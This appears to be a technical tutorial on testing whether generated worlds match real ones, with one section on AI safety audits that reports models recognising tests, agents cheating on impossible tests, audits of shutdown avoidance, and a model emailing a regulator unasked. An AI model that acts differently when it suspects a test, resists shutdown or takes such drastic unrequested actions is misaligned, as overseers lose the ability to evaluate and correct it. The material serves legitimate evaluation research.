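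The same thing can happen without any single obvious fault. Suppose each of d independent measurements is off by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is hard to see in a plot of any one of them. The best possible accuracy is 55% with one measurement, 65% with ten, 89% with a hundred and almost 100% with a thousand. Accuracy can no longer rank generators once it reaches 100% for all of them. Bischoff and colleagues found that a strong image classifier scored 100% against each of two generators of handwritten 1s, although the images from one looked clearly better.

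Research on furnished rooms shows how much the result can depend on how the designer draws the worlds. Generators in this field arrange furniture in an empty room, and researchers commonly report how accurately a classifier can tell pictures of the generated rooms from pictures of rooms in 3D-FRONT, a collection of synthetic interiors with professionally designed layouts. The generator in *ATISS* (2021), which adds one piece of furniture at a time, seemed close to perfect by this measure. The paper reports accuracies of 56% for bedrooms, 52% for living rooms, 48% for dining rooms and 52% for libraries, while two earlier generators scored between 82% and 97%. *DiffuScene* (2023), which presents a later generator, uses the same measure and takes a score near 50% to mean that the generated rooms are indistinguishable from real ones.

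In *SemLayoutDiff*, Sun, Goel and Chang (2025) then kept the same generated rooms and changed only how they drew them. They made a thousand rooms of each type with each generator and trained a new classifier for each drawing style. The results for bedrooms include LayoutGPT, which arranges furniture with a language model.

| Style of picture | ATISS | DiffuScene | LayoutGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture with its normal textures | 57% | 50% | 100% |
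| One colour per type of furniture, older colours | 88% | 54% | 99% |
| One colour per type of furniture, new colours | 94% | 58% | 93% |

The same ATISS bedrooms went from nearly indistinguishable to easily recognisable. The choice of colours also changed whether ATISS or LayoutGPT looked better.

Sun and colleagues then switched to their own drawing program, which raised the classifier's accuracy on DiffuScene from 58% to 72%. Moving the camera closer raised it to 87%. When they drew the real rooms with their true floor shapes and left the generated rooms on square floors, accuracy reached 100% even without the close camera. The classifier needed only the outline of the floor to tell these rooms apart, so we can learn almost nothing about the furniture from that result.

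The effect of the closer camera has a different explanation. These generators choose a type and size for each piece of furniture, and a separate program then picks the closest match from a catalogue. Sun and colleagues found that this program kept choosing from a very limited set of models, which the classifier could recognise once the pictures were large enough. Earlier researchers had drawn the furniture too small for this to show. Whether the lack of variety matters depends on the agent. It would probably affect a robot that has to recognise sofas, but may not affect one that only has to get around them.

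More recent scores are no easier to compare. *AccioScene* (2025) reports 59% for ATISS, with AlexNet, a standard image network, as the classifier. Under the stricter style of picture, the generator from Sun and colleagues, the best of the three they compared, scored between 87% and 97%, depending on how much of the room's architecture it received as input.

Some reported accuracies are below 50%, such as 44% for DiffuScene's dining rooms with normal textures. This is no better for the generator than 56%. A classifier that is reliably wrong has also found a difference, since reversing its answers would make it reliably right.

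### Making the two samples look alike

The simplest protection against artefacts is to process both samples with the same renderer, camera, resolution and video compression. Real worlds may need converting first. A designer could rebuild each real warehouse in the generator's simulator, or pass real videos through the part of a video generator that compresses and reconstructs frames, so that both samples have the same artefacts.

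The designer can also hide features that should not affect the test. *Mixed Diffusion for 3D Indoor Scene Synthesis* (2024) compares rooms from above and colours each object by type, as *DiffuScene* does, so the classifier cannot use wood grain or fabric. For a robot that steers by laser scanner, the designer might give the classifier only the scans.

Hiding features can conceal faults as well as artefacts, as the small pictures of furniture did. It is safer to run the test on several increasingly detailed representations, such as a list of objects, the floor layout and the full picture. If accuracy is 51% on the layout and 98% on the picture, the fault is probably in the appearance. She can then decide whether the agent's task depends on appearance, or train an agent with and without the artefact to find out. She also needs to split the 5% false alarm rate across these tests.

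### When the model under study is the classifier

An agent built on a large language model can often tell generated worlds from real ones without being trained to. Developers worry about this in safety evaluations, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in real use. In one common type of evaluation, used by Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, an *auditor* model invents a scenario, plays the user and writes the tool results, while the *target* model responds. The auditor is therefore a generator, and each audit is a generated world.

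In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a coding audit and one from real use, and asked it to identify which was which. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for real use. At 50% the judge does no better than chance, and at 0% it is always right. If the judge in effect scores each transcript for realism and picks the higher-scoring one as real, the win rate is one minus the AUC.

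In audits that tempted a coding agent to cheat on an impossible test, the win rate rose from 4.6% when the auditor made everything up to 32.8% when the auditor could copy real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The agent's rate of cheating did not change significantly, so a model's ability to recognise a test does not prove that it behaves differently in one.

More realistic surroundings helped less when the scenario was strange. In audits where the target learned it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, the win rate stayed near 0% even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and also adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%.

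A real transcript will not always score 50% either. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, the judge tended to mistake harmful requests from real users for tests. Scores therefore need a baseline from real data, just as the divergences between real and simulated users did.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) built such a baseline into their experiment. They cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them. The continued sessions had a win rate of 0.42 and the original sessions 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.040 to +0.015 for the difference. Audits that the auditor wrote from scratch had a win rate of 0.29. The comparison somewhat favors the continuations, because the judge also read the real part of each session and the auditor added at most three exchanges.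 The 90 continuations came from only ten sessions, which the interval takes into account.

### What happens when the generator optimises for realism

A designer who has a realism score may want to use it to improve the worlds. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, using a method they call *critique refinement*. Each time the auditor is about to act, the method does the following.

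1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result.
2. A copy of the target model criticises the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. A copy of the target model compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.

In the main experiment, four drafts went through two rounds of this in parallel, and a copy of the target then chose among the four results. Across 149 scenarios, the win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for its Claude Opus 4.8. It rose from 1% to 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 14% to 23% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each target was also the judge, and every rate was still well below 50%.

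The win rate depends on the judge as well as on the audits. In a related experiment with a slightly different method, unmodified audits won 66% of comparisons when the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was both target and judge, 12% when Sonnet 4.6 was, and 3% when Opus 4.7 was. So audits that look realistic to one agent may be easy for its successor to recognise.

As the audits became more realistic, they followed their instructions less closely. Each audit starts from a *seed instruction* that specifies what the scenario should test, and language-model judges scored adherence to it from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.5 as the target, adherence fell from 0.88 to 0.73, and it fell less for the other three models. In a separate run on Sonnet 4.6 with up to 16 rounds of criticism, the win rate rose from 9% to 34% while adherence fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

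To find out why adherence fell more with GPT-5.5, Ahlqvist and colleagues replaced it with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Adherence recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. GPT-5.5 mentioned the scenario's specific goal in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, so its advice more often led the auditor away from that goal.

Drift does not explain the whole gain in realism, because the win rate also rose among scenarios where adherence had barely fallen. But the audits also became longer, more gradual and less blunt, changes that an adherence score may not capture. In the original audits, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was mostly drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to turn to. The more realistic audits never created that situation, and the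 behaviour largely disappeared. GPT-5.5's score therefore improved partly because the test changed, and the improvement persisted even among audits that still matched their instructions.

Selection can also make the worlds look more realistic than they are. As a comparison, Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor make several attempts at each scenario and kept the most realistic one. For Sonnet 4.6, the selected attempts won 26% of the comparisons used to select them, but only 18% of comparisons with other real transcripts. A designer who filters generated worlds with a classifier should measure the result against reference worlds not used in the filtering.

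Another method in the same paper leaves the scenario to the auditor but runs the target inside the software that real users run it in, such as Claude Code. In coding audits, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. The researchers also had the auditor recreate 50 real coding tasks, which removes any difference in the task. On these tasks, no single method brought either model's win rate to 20%, so much of the remaining gap must lie in the simulated environment.

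All this evidence comes from simulated evaluations. None of these researchers trained an agent in the worlds they had made more realistic, so the effect on training is an inference. But selecting training worlds for realism would favour ordinary worlds in the same way. The designer in the earlier example puts a collapsed shelf in 5% of her training worlds, although only one real warehouse in 10,000 has one. A good classifier will give a world with a collapsed shelf only a 0.2% probability of being real. If she then keeps the worlds that look most real to the classifier, she will discard those with collapsed shelves first. To avoid this, she can fix the number of worlds of each kind beforehand and use the classifier only to choose among worlds of the same kind.

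## Detecting, locating and describing a shift

After a rejection, the designer knows that P and Q differ, but not which worlds are responsible or what to do about them. Engineers who run image classifiers face the same problem under *dataset shift*, when the images a classifier receives in use differ from its training images. A designer can adapt many of their methods to worlds.

### What a benchmark of shift detectors found

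Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared detectors on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They altered one of the two samples in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing images of one class. Each detector combined a representation with a test. One detector was a classifier two-sample test. For most of the others, the test was either a single MMD test on the whole representation or a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number in it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is

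Z = max |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of a sample with a value of at most z. With K separate tests, they rejected if any p-value fell below 5%/K, which is the *Bonferroni correction*. The table shows how often a selection of the detectors noticed a shift, averaged over all the alterations.

| Representation | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier | Each number separately | 47% | 70% | 79% |
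| Raw pixels | Each number separately | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Compressed image from an untrained network | MMD | 43% | 61% | – |
| Class probabilities | MMD | 35% | 50% | – |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | – |
| Classifier trained to separate the samples | Accuracy | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best combination tested each of a classifier's ten class probabilities separately. Running many single tests worked about as well as MMD, which Rabanser and colleagues had not expected given the heavy correction for multiple tests.

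A robot's policy has no classes, but it usually gives a probability to each action. A designer could record these probabilities at fixed points in every world and test each probability separately. She would need worlds the policy was not trained on, because a policy may act more confidently in its training worlds, and the test could then reject even if P = Q.

Removing images of one class was among the hardest alterations to detect. The best detector caught it 7% of the time with 200 images and 40% with 1,000. Of the alterations, this one is most like a generator that makes one kind of world too rarely, so that fault may also be hard to detect.

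Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison on ImageNet photographs with three stronger networks. Separate tests on the class probabilities came second overall and did especially well with 500 images or more. A new detector did better with small samples. It learns from the reference images what share should exceed each of ten confidence thresholds, and reports a shift when too few new images do. With 50 images and one of the networks, its AUC was 0.95, against 0.87 for the separate tests. It is also about 200,000 times faster with a million reference images, though this matters little when generating the worlds takes most of the computation.

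That detector reacts only when confidence falls. A generator that leaves out the difficult worlds would probably make a policy more confident, so the detector would miss the omission. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also found that methods for spotting single odd images did poorly at detecting shifts in a whole sample. The warehouse generator illustrates a possible reason, because each of its worlds is ordinary and only the share containing a person is wrong.

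Newer detectors still do not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models that make predictions from tables of data, describes four datasets where a shift reduced accuracy only slightly. Every standard detector tested, including MMD, still separated the shifted data from the original with an AUC of at least 0.9. As a partial remedy, Rabanser and colleagues suggest measuring a model's accuracy on the examples that most clearly belong to the new distribution. The designer can likewise run her agent in the reference worlds that look least like generated ones. If it does badly there, she still has to check whether those worlds are simply harder.

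### The price of testing many attributes

Suppose the designer tests 20 unrelated attributes at the 5% level. With a perfect generator, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each attribute to 5%/20 = 0.25%. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, whether or not the attributes are related.

The stricter threshold raises z₁ in the sample-size formula from 1.96 to 3.02. To detect people in 10% of worlds instead of 20%, the designer now needs

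(3.02 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.01 ≈ 370

worlds per sample instead of 196. If she keeps to 200, her power drops from 80% to about 40%. Further attributes cost less, since 100 attributes require about 470 worlds and 1,000 require about 600.

If she suspects one attribute in particular, she can test it with fewer worlds. For example, she could test for people at the 2.5% level and divide the other 2.5% among the remaining 19 attributes. The test for people then needs about 240 worlds per sample.

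The correction is stricter than necessary when attributes overlap, as "number of people" and "a person is present" do. To avoid this, the designer can run one permutation test whose statistic is the largest of the 20 differences, each divided by its standard deviation. Shuffling whole worlds preserves the relations between attributes, so the test's threshold accounts for them. If the attributes are unrelated, the test is only slightly less strict than the correction.

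### What single-feature tests miss

Suppose the designer wants people in 20% of worlds and dim light in 50%, independently of each other. The generator gets both shares right but never puts a person in dim light.

| Kind of world | P | Q | P − Q | P / Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, dim light | 10% | 0% | +0.10 | infinite |
| Person, bright light | 10% | 20% | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| No person, dim light | 40% | 50% | −0.10 | 0.80 |
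| No person, bright light | 40% | 30% | +0.10 | 1.33 |

The total variation distance is ½ × 0.40 = 0.20, twice as large as in the original warehouse example. But people and light each have the same distribution in the generated worlds as in the intended ones, so a test on either alone cannot detect the shift, however many worlds she uses.

She could also test pairs of attributes. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, which makes 210 tests when added to the 20 for single attributes. Even after correcting for that many tests, about 160 worlds per sample would be enough to detect this fault, because a combination that should appear in 10% of worlds never does. But there are 1,140 sets of three, and 20 yes-or-no attributes allow about a million complete descriptions. A joint test, such as MMD or a flexible classifier, doesn't require her to list the combinations, but it has less power to detect a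 fault in any one of them than a test designed for that combination.

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) checks single factors and combinations of factors separately. It studies learned world models, which predict what follows from an action. In one training task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, so when the agent is far from the block, it usually moves towards the block. In a new task, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. Many of the new task's combinations of position and movement are unfamiliar, although each position and movement is familiar on its own.

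For factors such as the block's position, they required nearly all values in the new task to lie within the range seen in training and in regions where the training data was not unusually sparse. They dropped the range check for angles that wrap around, such as the block's. Every factor in all eight new tasks passed. They then joined the action and the full state into one list of up to 33 numbers, estimated the density of such lists in the training data, and counted how many lists from the new task fell in regions denser than those of the sparsest 1% of training lists. A task can score low on this joint check even if every factor passes individually.

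The unfamiliar combinations hurt performance most when the agent had to handle an object. Prediction errors in those tasks often rose by a factor of ten to a thousand, even when the models received exact positions instead of images. With exact positions, planning still worked in tasks where the agent only moved through free space. Likewise, the missing combination in the warehouse may not matter for a robot that detects people by laser, but a robot with a camera would never have practised the case in which people are hardest to see.

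These checks detect unfamiliar values, not wrong frequencies, so a generator that put a person in 90% of worlds could pass them. Nam and colleagues also set the joint threshold with the same training data they used to estimate the density. Each training example raises the estimated density at its own position, so fresh examples from the original task would tend to score lower too. A designer who copies the method should score held-out reference worlds for comparison.

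### Testing a generator again and again

A designer rarely tests a generator only once, since she may add worlds until the result seems clear or test again after every update. A permutation test limits false alarms to 5% when the sample size is chosen beforehand. If she tests ten times as the sample steadily grows and stops at the first p-value below 5%, she will reject a perfect generator about 19% of the time, and if she keeps testing indefinitely, she will eventually reject it.

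Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, treat the test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis.

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Use the earlier worlds to choose a stake λ, below 1, and a function g, with values between −½ and ½, that tends to be higher on reference worlds than on generated ones.
3. Draw one reference world x and one generated world y, and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ[g(x) − g(y)].
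4. Reject P = Q if the wealth ever reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Otherwise, continue with the next pair.

If P = Q, x and y are interchangeable, so g(x) − g(y) is zero on average and no choice of g or λ makes the wealth grow on average. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however often the designer checks it.

In the original warehouse example, let g be ½ if there is a person and −½ if there isn't. The best stake λ is about 0.38. The wealth grows by 38% when only the reference world has a person, which happens in 18% of pairs, and shrinks by 38% when only the generated world does, which happens in 8%. Otherwise it stays the same. The wealth takes about 160 pairs on average to reach 20, though the number varies widely. A designer who has to learn g and λ as she goes will need more pairs. If she can't name an attribute in advance, she can use an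 estimate of the MMD witness function as g, as Shekhar and Ramdas do.

The method also works when the distributions change over time, provided the null hypothesis is that they match at every step. The designer can carry her wealth over from one version of the generator to the next, but she may have lost most of it betting against good versions by the time a bad one arrives. If she starts again from 1 at each update, every version has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. For ten planned updates, she can keep the total at 5% by raising an alarm only when her wealth reaches 200.

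Sometimes the person running the test does not know when a change might occur, for example because a provider can alter a hosted model without notice. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) deals with this by starting a new bet at every step and combining all the bets. Such a method controls the average time until a false alarm rather than the chance of ever having one.

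The basic betting test also uses up a fresh reference world for every generated one. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, compare all new worlds with one fixed reference sample instead. The designer first reduces each world to a single number, such as aisle width. The n reference values divide the line into n + 1 gaps, and she records the gap in which each new world falls. These results are not independent, because an unusually wide gap will keep catching new worlds. Kuang and Xia show that if P = Q and N_j of the first t − 1 new worlds fell in gap j, the next one falls there with probability

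(1 + N_j) / (n + t).

With four reference worlds, for example, the first new world has a 1/5 chance of falling in any one gap, and the second has a 2/6 chance of falling in the same gap as the first. Bets at these odds keep the false alarm rate at 5%.

The type of bet determines which faults the test can find. A bet on high or low ranks detects aisles that are too wide, but not a generator that makes too many very narrow and very wide aisles. A bet on extreme ranks detects that fault, and the designer can split her initial wealth between the two bets. Kuang and Xia also prove that a fixed reference sample limits the power of every method that makes no assumptions about P, even with unlimited generated worlds.

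### Finding the worlds responsible

The MMD witness function and a classifier's scores can both help identify individual worlds whose probability differs between P and Q. If the kernel is 1 when two worlds match in both people and light, and 0 otherwise, the witness function equals the P − Q column in the table above. A good classifier's scores instead rank the worlds by P / Q.

The witness function and the classifier can therefore rank different worlds highest. The witness function gives the same value to people in dim light and to empty aisles in bright light, while the classifier ranks the missing combination clearly first. The classifier's ranking is more useful for finding rare kinds of world the generator omits, provided the reference sample contains any.

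With a Gaussian kernel, the witness function is a smoothed version of P − Q. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) describes it as a measure of coherent departures rather than isolated improbable points, so one bizarre world will not stand out unless others resemble it. The function also cannot be plotted when the embedding has hundreds of dimensions. *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power* (2016) instead searches for a few locations where the two samples are easiest to distinguish. A simpler option is to look at the twenty worlds with the highest witness values and the twenty with the lowest.

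Some worlds will have the highest scores even if P = Q, so the designer should not interpret high scores until she has evidence that P and Q differ. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (2021) gets both the scores and the evidence from one witness function. It learns the function on one part of the data and uses the rest to test whether the function's average differs between the two samples.

Rabanser and colleagues used this approach to find an unexpected difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits. Their tests rejected the hypothesis that both sets came from one distribution, and many of the images that the classifier ranked as most distinctive were sixes. On average, the training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. The difference did not noticeably affect a digit classifier.

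### Separating layouts from responses

A generator can get the starting layouts wrong, or it can get them right and respond wrongly to what the robot does. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, offer a way to separate such cases. They wrote it for features X and labels Y, but X could be a warehouse's layout and Y what happens when a fixed policy approaches a person. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sources then splits into two parts,

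KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y given X).

They train one classifier on X and another on X and Y together, use each to estimate a ratio of probabilities, and average the ratio's logarithm over held-out examples. The averages estimate KL(X) and KL(X, Y), and subtracting the first from the second leaves the part of the difference due to responses. If two sources have the same layouts but people step aside in only one, KL(X) is zero and the whole difference is in the responses.

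To test the layouts, the designer shuffles the sample labels as usual. The test for responses instead replaces each observed outcome with a draw from a fitted model of Y given X, so its false alarm rate can exceed 5% by as much as that model's error. With a small reference sample and varied layouts, that error could be large.

### Putting the difference into words

Looking through extreme worlds by hand is slow, and a person may notice only the faults they expect. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 read five texts from each of two groups and propose a difference. They gathered 60 proposals, partly from texts a classifier had picked as typical of each group. A second model then checked every proposal on 400 random pairs of texts.

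They tested this on 54 pairs of groups that people had already described. A small version of GPT-3 without the second model or any extra training came close to the human description in 7% of cases, counting the best of five attempts. Extra training and the second model raised this to 61%, and a larger version of GPT-3 reached 76%.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, also told the model what the user wanted to know. They tested this on artificial problems that had a known answer and a more obvious but irrelevant difference. GPT-4 found the answer 27% of the time with both the goal and the checking step, 15% with only the check, 8% with only the goal and 5% with neither. A warehouse designer might ask for differences that could affect navigation, so that the model doesn't just report the colour of the floor.

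A fluent description of a shift can still be false, so the designer needs to test it on worlds that were not used to produce it.

1. Split both samples in half, keeping related worlds together.
2. Give a language model about twenty worlds from each first half, as text or images, and ask how they differ.
3. Turn each proposal into a question about a single world, such as "Is there a person in dim light?"
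4. Have another model answer the question for the held-out worlds without knowing their source.
5. Compare the shares of "yes" answers, and correct for the number of proposals tested.

If "a person in dim light" is the only proposed description, a test with about 80 held-out worlds per sample has 80% power. Describing a fault that single-feature tests cannot detect therefore makes it one more feature to test.

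With many proposals, the designer may prefer the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* to Bonferroni. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last p-value that is at most (its position / m) × 10%, and accepts every proposal up to that point. For independent tests, on average at most 10% of the accepted proposals are false. Zhong and colleagues applied it to 21 differences they had selected from real collections of text, and kept 13 of them.

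Their results also show why the check needs care. For the five differences they discuss in detail, the model's estimate of the gap between the groups was always larger than the human judges' estimate on held-out texts, and usually about twice as large. For example, the model put the gap in complaints about legroom between two airlines at 38 percentage points, and the judges put it at 16. The model and the judges may have read the texts differently, but the model had also scored the same half of the data that the proposals came from, which could have inflated its estimates.

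Current methods still separate proposing a difference from checking it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) typically shows a model 20 pairs of responses, then runs a blinded test on responses to other prompts. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports how often the described behaviour appears in held-out pairs and how often it points to the right source when it does. Reporting both distinguishes a rare but reliable difference from a common but weak one.

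*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) presents the method closest to one for visual worlds. A vision-language model proposes differences from a subset of driving images, captions or embeddings, and a second component ranks those differences on the full datasets. The full datasets include the images used to propose the differences, so a designer who wants a valid p-value should first set aside some images for the test.

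A description that passes still identifies only a correlation. In the example above, "an empty aisle in bright light" is more common in the reference worlds and would also pass with enough data, but changing the lighting in empty aisles would not fix the generator.

### Reweighting and filtering worlds

The designer can sometimes correct the generated worlds without changing the generator. If she has a good estimate of P(x)/Q(x) from a classifier, she can weight each world by that ratio in training, or keep each world with a probability proportional to it. In the original warehouse example, where the weights are 2 and 0.89, she would keep every world with a person and 44% of the others. Half of the worlds would remain, and the correct share of them would contain a person.

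Large weights are expensive. Suppose she wants a collapsed shelf in 5% of training worlds and the generator makes one in 0.1%. Each collapse then needs a weight of 50. A weighted sample has an effective size of

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

so 1,000 generated worlds count as only about 290. On average just one of them contains a collapse, and the robot would see that same shelf fall again and again.

Weighting cannot restore a kind of world that the generator never produces. Maia Polo and colleagues must assume that every kind of example in the target distribution can also occur in the source, and the generator that never puts people in dim light breaks this assumption. If the designer applies the correct weights to the worlds it does produce, the total variation distance to P falls from 0.20 to 0.10, but the share of worlds with a person also falls, from the correct 20% to 11%. This happens because the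 weights halve the count of worlds with people in bright light, and there are none with people in dim light to replace them.

She may not notice the problem from the individual weights, because no generated world receives an infinite weight. But the weights should average 1 over the generated worlds, and here they average 0.90, which matches the missing 10% of P. A good classifier will also give one in ten reference worlds a probability close to 1 of coming from the reference set.

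The designer can fix this by generating the missing worlds. If she prompts the generator for 100 worlds with a person in dim light and adds them to reweighted worlds with a total weight of 900, all four kinds will have their intended shares. She should then test the new worlds against reference worlds of the same kind, because the prompt may change more than the lighting.

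## From finding no difference to showing that worlds are close enough

Suppose the designer compares 50 reference warehouses with 50 generated ones and finds no significant difference in the share with a person in the aisle. If the generator has halved that share from 20% to 10%, a test with this many samples misses the difference about 71% of the time. A perfect generator would pass 95% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence of a match because it is only about 1.3 times as likely with a perfect generator as with this bad one.

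Researchers often mistake such a pass for proof. In *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, Lakens (2017) searched one journal for "no effect" and found 108 articles, almost all of which based the claim on a non-significant result.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 100,000 worlds in each sample, the test has about 80% power to detect a fall from 20% to 19.5%, which would make no difference to the robot. No generator is perfect, so with enough worlds the test rejects almost any generator. *Refereeing the Referees* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2024), which compares tests for generators used in physics, warns that a strong rejection can be hard to interpret for this reason.

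### Reversing the hypotheses

An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the generator is not good enough. The designer chooses a distance D and an *equivalence margin* θ, the largest difference she will accept, and tests

H₀: D(P, Q) ≥ θ against H₁: D(P, Q) < θ.

Rejecting the null hypothesis is now evidence that P and Q are close. A type I error means approving a generator whose worlds are too far from the intended distribution, and the level of the test limits how often this happens. The test cannot reject with too few worlds, so a small sample no longer makes approval more likely.

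The method comes from drug research, where a manufacturer may need to show that a cheap copy of a drug behaves like the original in the body. *Guidance for Industry*, an older document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls for a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' averages. The interval has to lie within set limits, usually 80% to 125%.

### Two one-sided tests for one attribute

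At the blind corner, the robot learns the right policy as long as more than 15% of its training worlds have a person. The intended share is 20%, so the designer might choose a margin of 5 percentage points in either direction. Let d be the generated share minus the intended share, d̂ its estimate from the samples, and SE the standard error of that estimate. The *two one-sided tests* procedure has three steps.

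1. Test the hypothesis that d ≤ −0.05, and reject it at the 5% level if (d̂ + 0.05)/SE is at least 1.645.
2. Test the hypothesis that d ≥ 0.05, and reject it if (d̂ − 0.05)/SE is at most −1.645.
3. Conclude that d lies between −0.05 and 0.05 only if both tests reject.

Requiring both one-sided tests to reject at the 5% level gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval, d̂ ± 1.645 SE, lies entirely inside the margin. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing. If the true d is outside the margin, it is beyond only one of the limits, so a false approval requires a false rejection in the test for that limit, which has at most a 5% chance.

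An ordinary test and an equivalence test can agree or disagree, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Worlds per sample | Reference share | Generated share | 90% interval for d, in points | Significantly different? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 18% | −14.9 to 10.9 | No | Not shown |
| 1,100 | 20% | 18% | −4.8 to 0.8 | No | Yes |
| 1,100 | 20% | 10% | −12.5 to −7.5 | Yes | Not shown |
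| 20,000 | 20% | 18.5% | −2.1 to −0.9 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row the generator is certainly imperfect and also good enough.

Lakens gives the number of worlds needed in each sample, if P and Q have the same true share, as

n = 2(z_α + z_β/2)² / Δ²,

where Δ is the margin in standard deviations. For a 5% level and 80% power, z_α = 1.645 and z_β/2 = 1.28. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no attribute with a share of 20% is 0.4, so Δ = 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 and n is about 1,100. With fewer than about 350 worlds per sample, the interval is wider than the margin even when the two observed shares are both exactly 20%. The 200 worlds that were enough to detect a fall to 10% are therefore too few to approve anything at this margin.

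Halving the margin quadruples the number of worlds needed, so a margin of 1 point would take about 27,000 per sample. A generator within the margin can still fail the test if its true share is close to the limit. For example, a generator with a true share of 18% has only a 55% chance of passing with 1,100 worlds per sample.

If the designer requires 20 attributes to pass, she again needs no correction, because a generator outside the margin on any one of them has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. But a good generator has to pass all 20 tests, and with 80% power on each of 20 unrelated attributes, it would do so only about 1% of the time. To raise that to 80%, she would need about 2,200 worlds per sample if every attribute varied as much as this one.

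### Equivalence tests with MMD

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) extends the idea from single attributes to whole distributions, using MMD as the distance. Here, P̂ is the reference sample and Q̂ is the generated sample. The paper's estimate of MMD(P̂, Q̂) includes each world's similarity to itself, so it is never negative.

A permutation test cannot supply the threshold. Under the null hypothesis P and Q differ, so the worlds are not exchangeable, but shuffling the labels would simulate the case where P and Q are equal. Liu and Gandy offer two other ways to set the threshold.

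The *normal* version computes

S = √N × [MMD²(P̂, Q̂) − θ²] / σ̂,

where N is the total number of worlds and σ̂ is an estimate of the noise in MMD², obtained by leaving out each world in turn. It approves the generator if S is below −1.645. When P and Q differ and the samples are large, the estimate of MMD² follows a bell curve, which justifies the threshold. The approximation gets worse as the true distance approaches zero, so it is least reliable when the margin is small.

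The *bootstrap* version avoids the bell curve.

1. Compute MMD(P̂, Q̂).
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the reference worlds, with replacement, and compute its MMD from the original reference sample.
3. Do the same with the generated worlds, and add the two distances.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, and find the value η that 95% of the sums fall below.
5. Approve the generator if MMD(P̂, Q̂) + η < θ.

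The threshold works because MMD obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

MMD(P, Q) ≤ MMD(P, P̂) + MMD(P̂, Q̂) + MMD(Q̂, Q).

The first and last terms on the right are the sampling errors of the two samples. Redrawing the worlds gives an estimate of how large their sum can be. If the true distance is at least θ, the generator can pass the test only when that sum exceeds η, which happens at most about 5% of the time.

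For the single warehouse attribute and the matching kernel, MMD is √2 times the difference in shares, so we can compare these tests with the two one-sided tests. The table uses a margin equivalent to 5 points and a large-sample approximation. Each cell gives the chance of approving a perfect generator, then the chance of approving one exactly 5 points off. The second chance should be at most 5%.

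| Worlds per sample | Two one-sided tests | MMD, normal | MMD, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0%, 0% | 33%, 16% | 0%, 0% |
| 1,100 | 80%, 5% | 91%, 11% | 51%, 1% |
| 5,000 | 100%, 5% | 100%, 8% | 100%, 1% |

The normal version accepts too many bad generators because σ̂ shrinks along with the observed distance, so when two samples happen to look alike, the test also underestimates how much they could have differed. The bootstrap version is conservative because the two sampling errors rarely add up in the worst possible way. It would need about 1,600 worlds per sample to reach 80% power.

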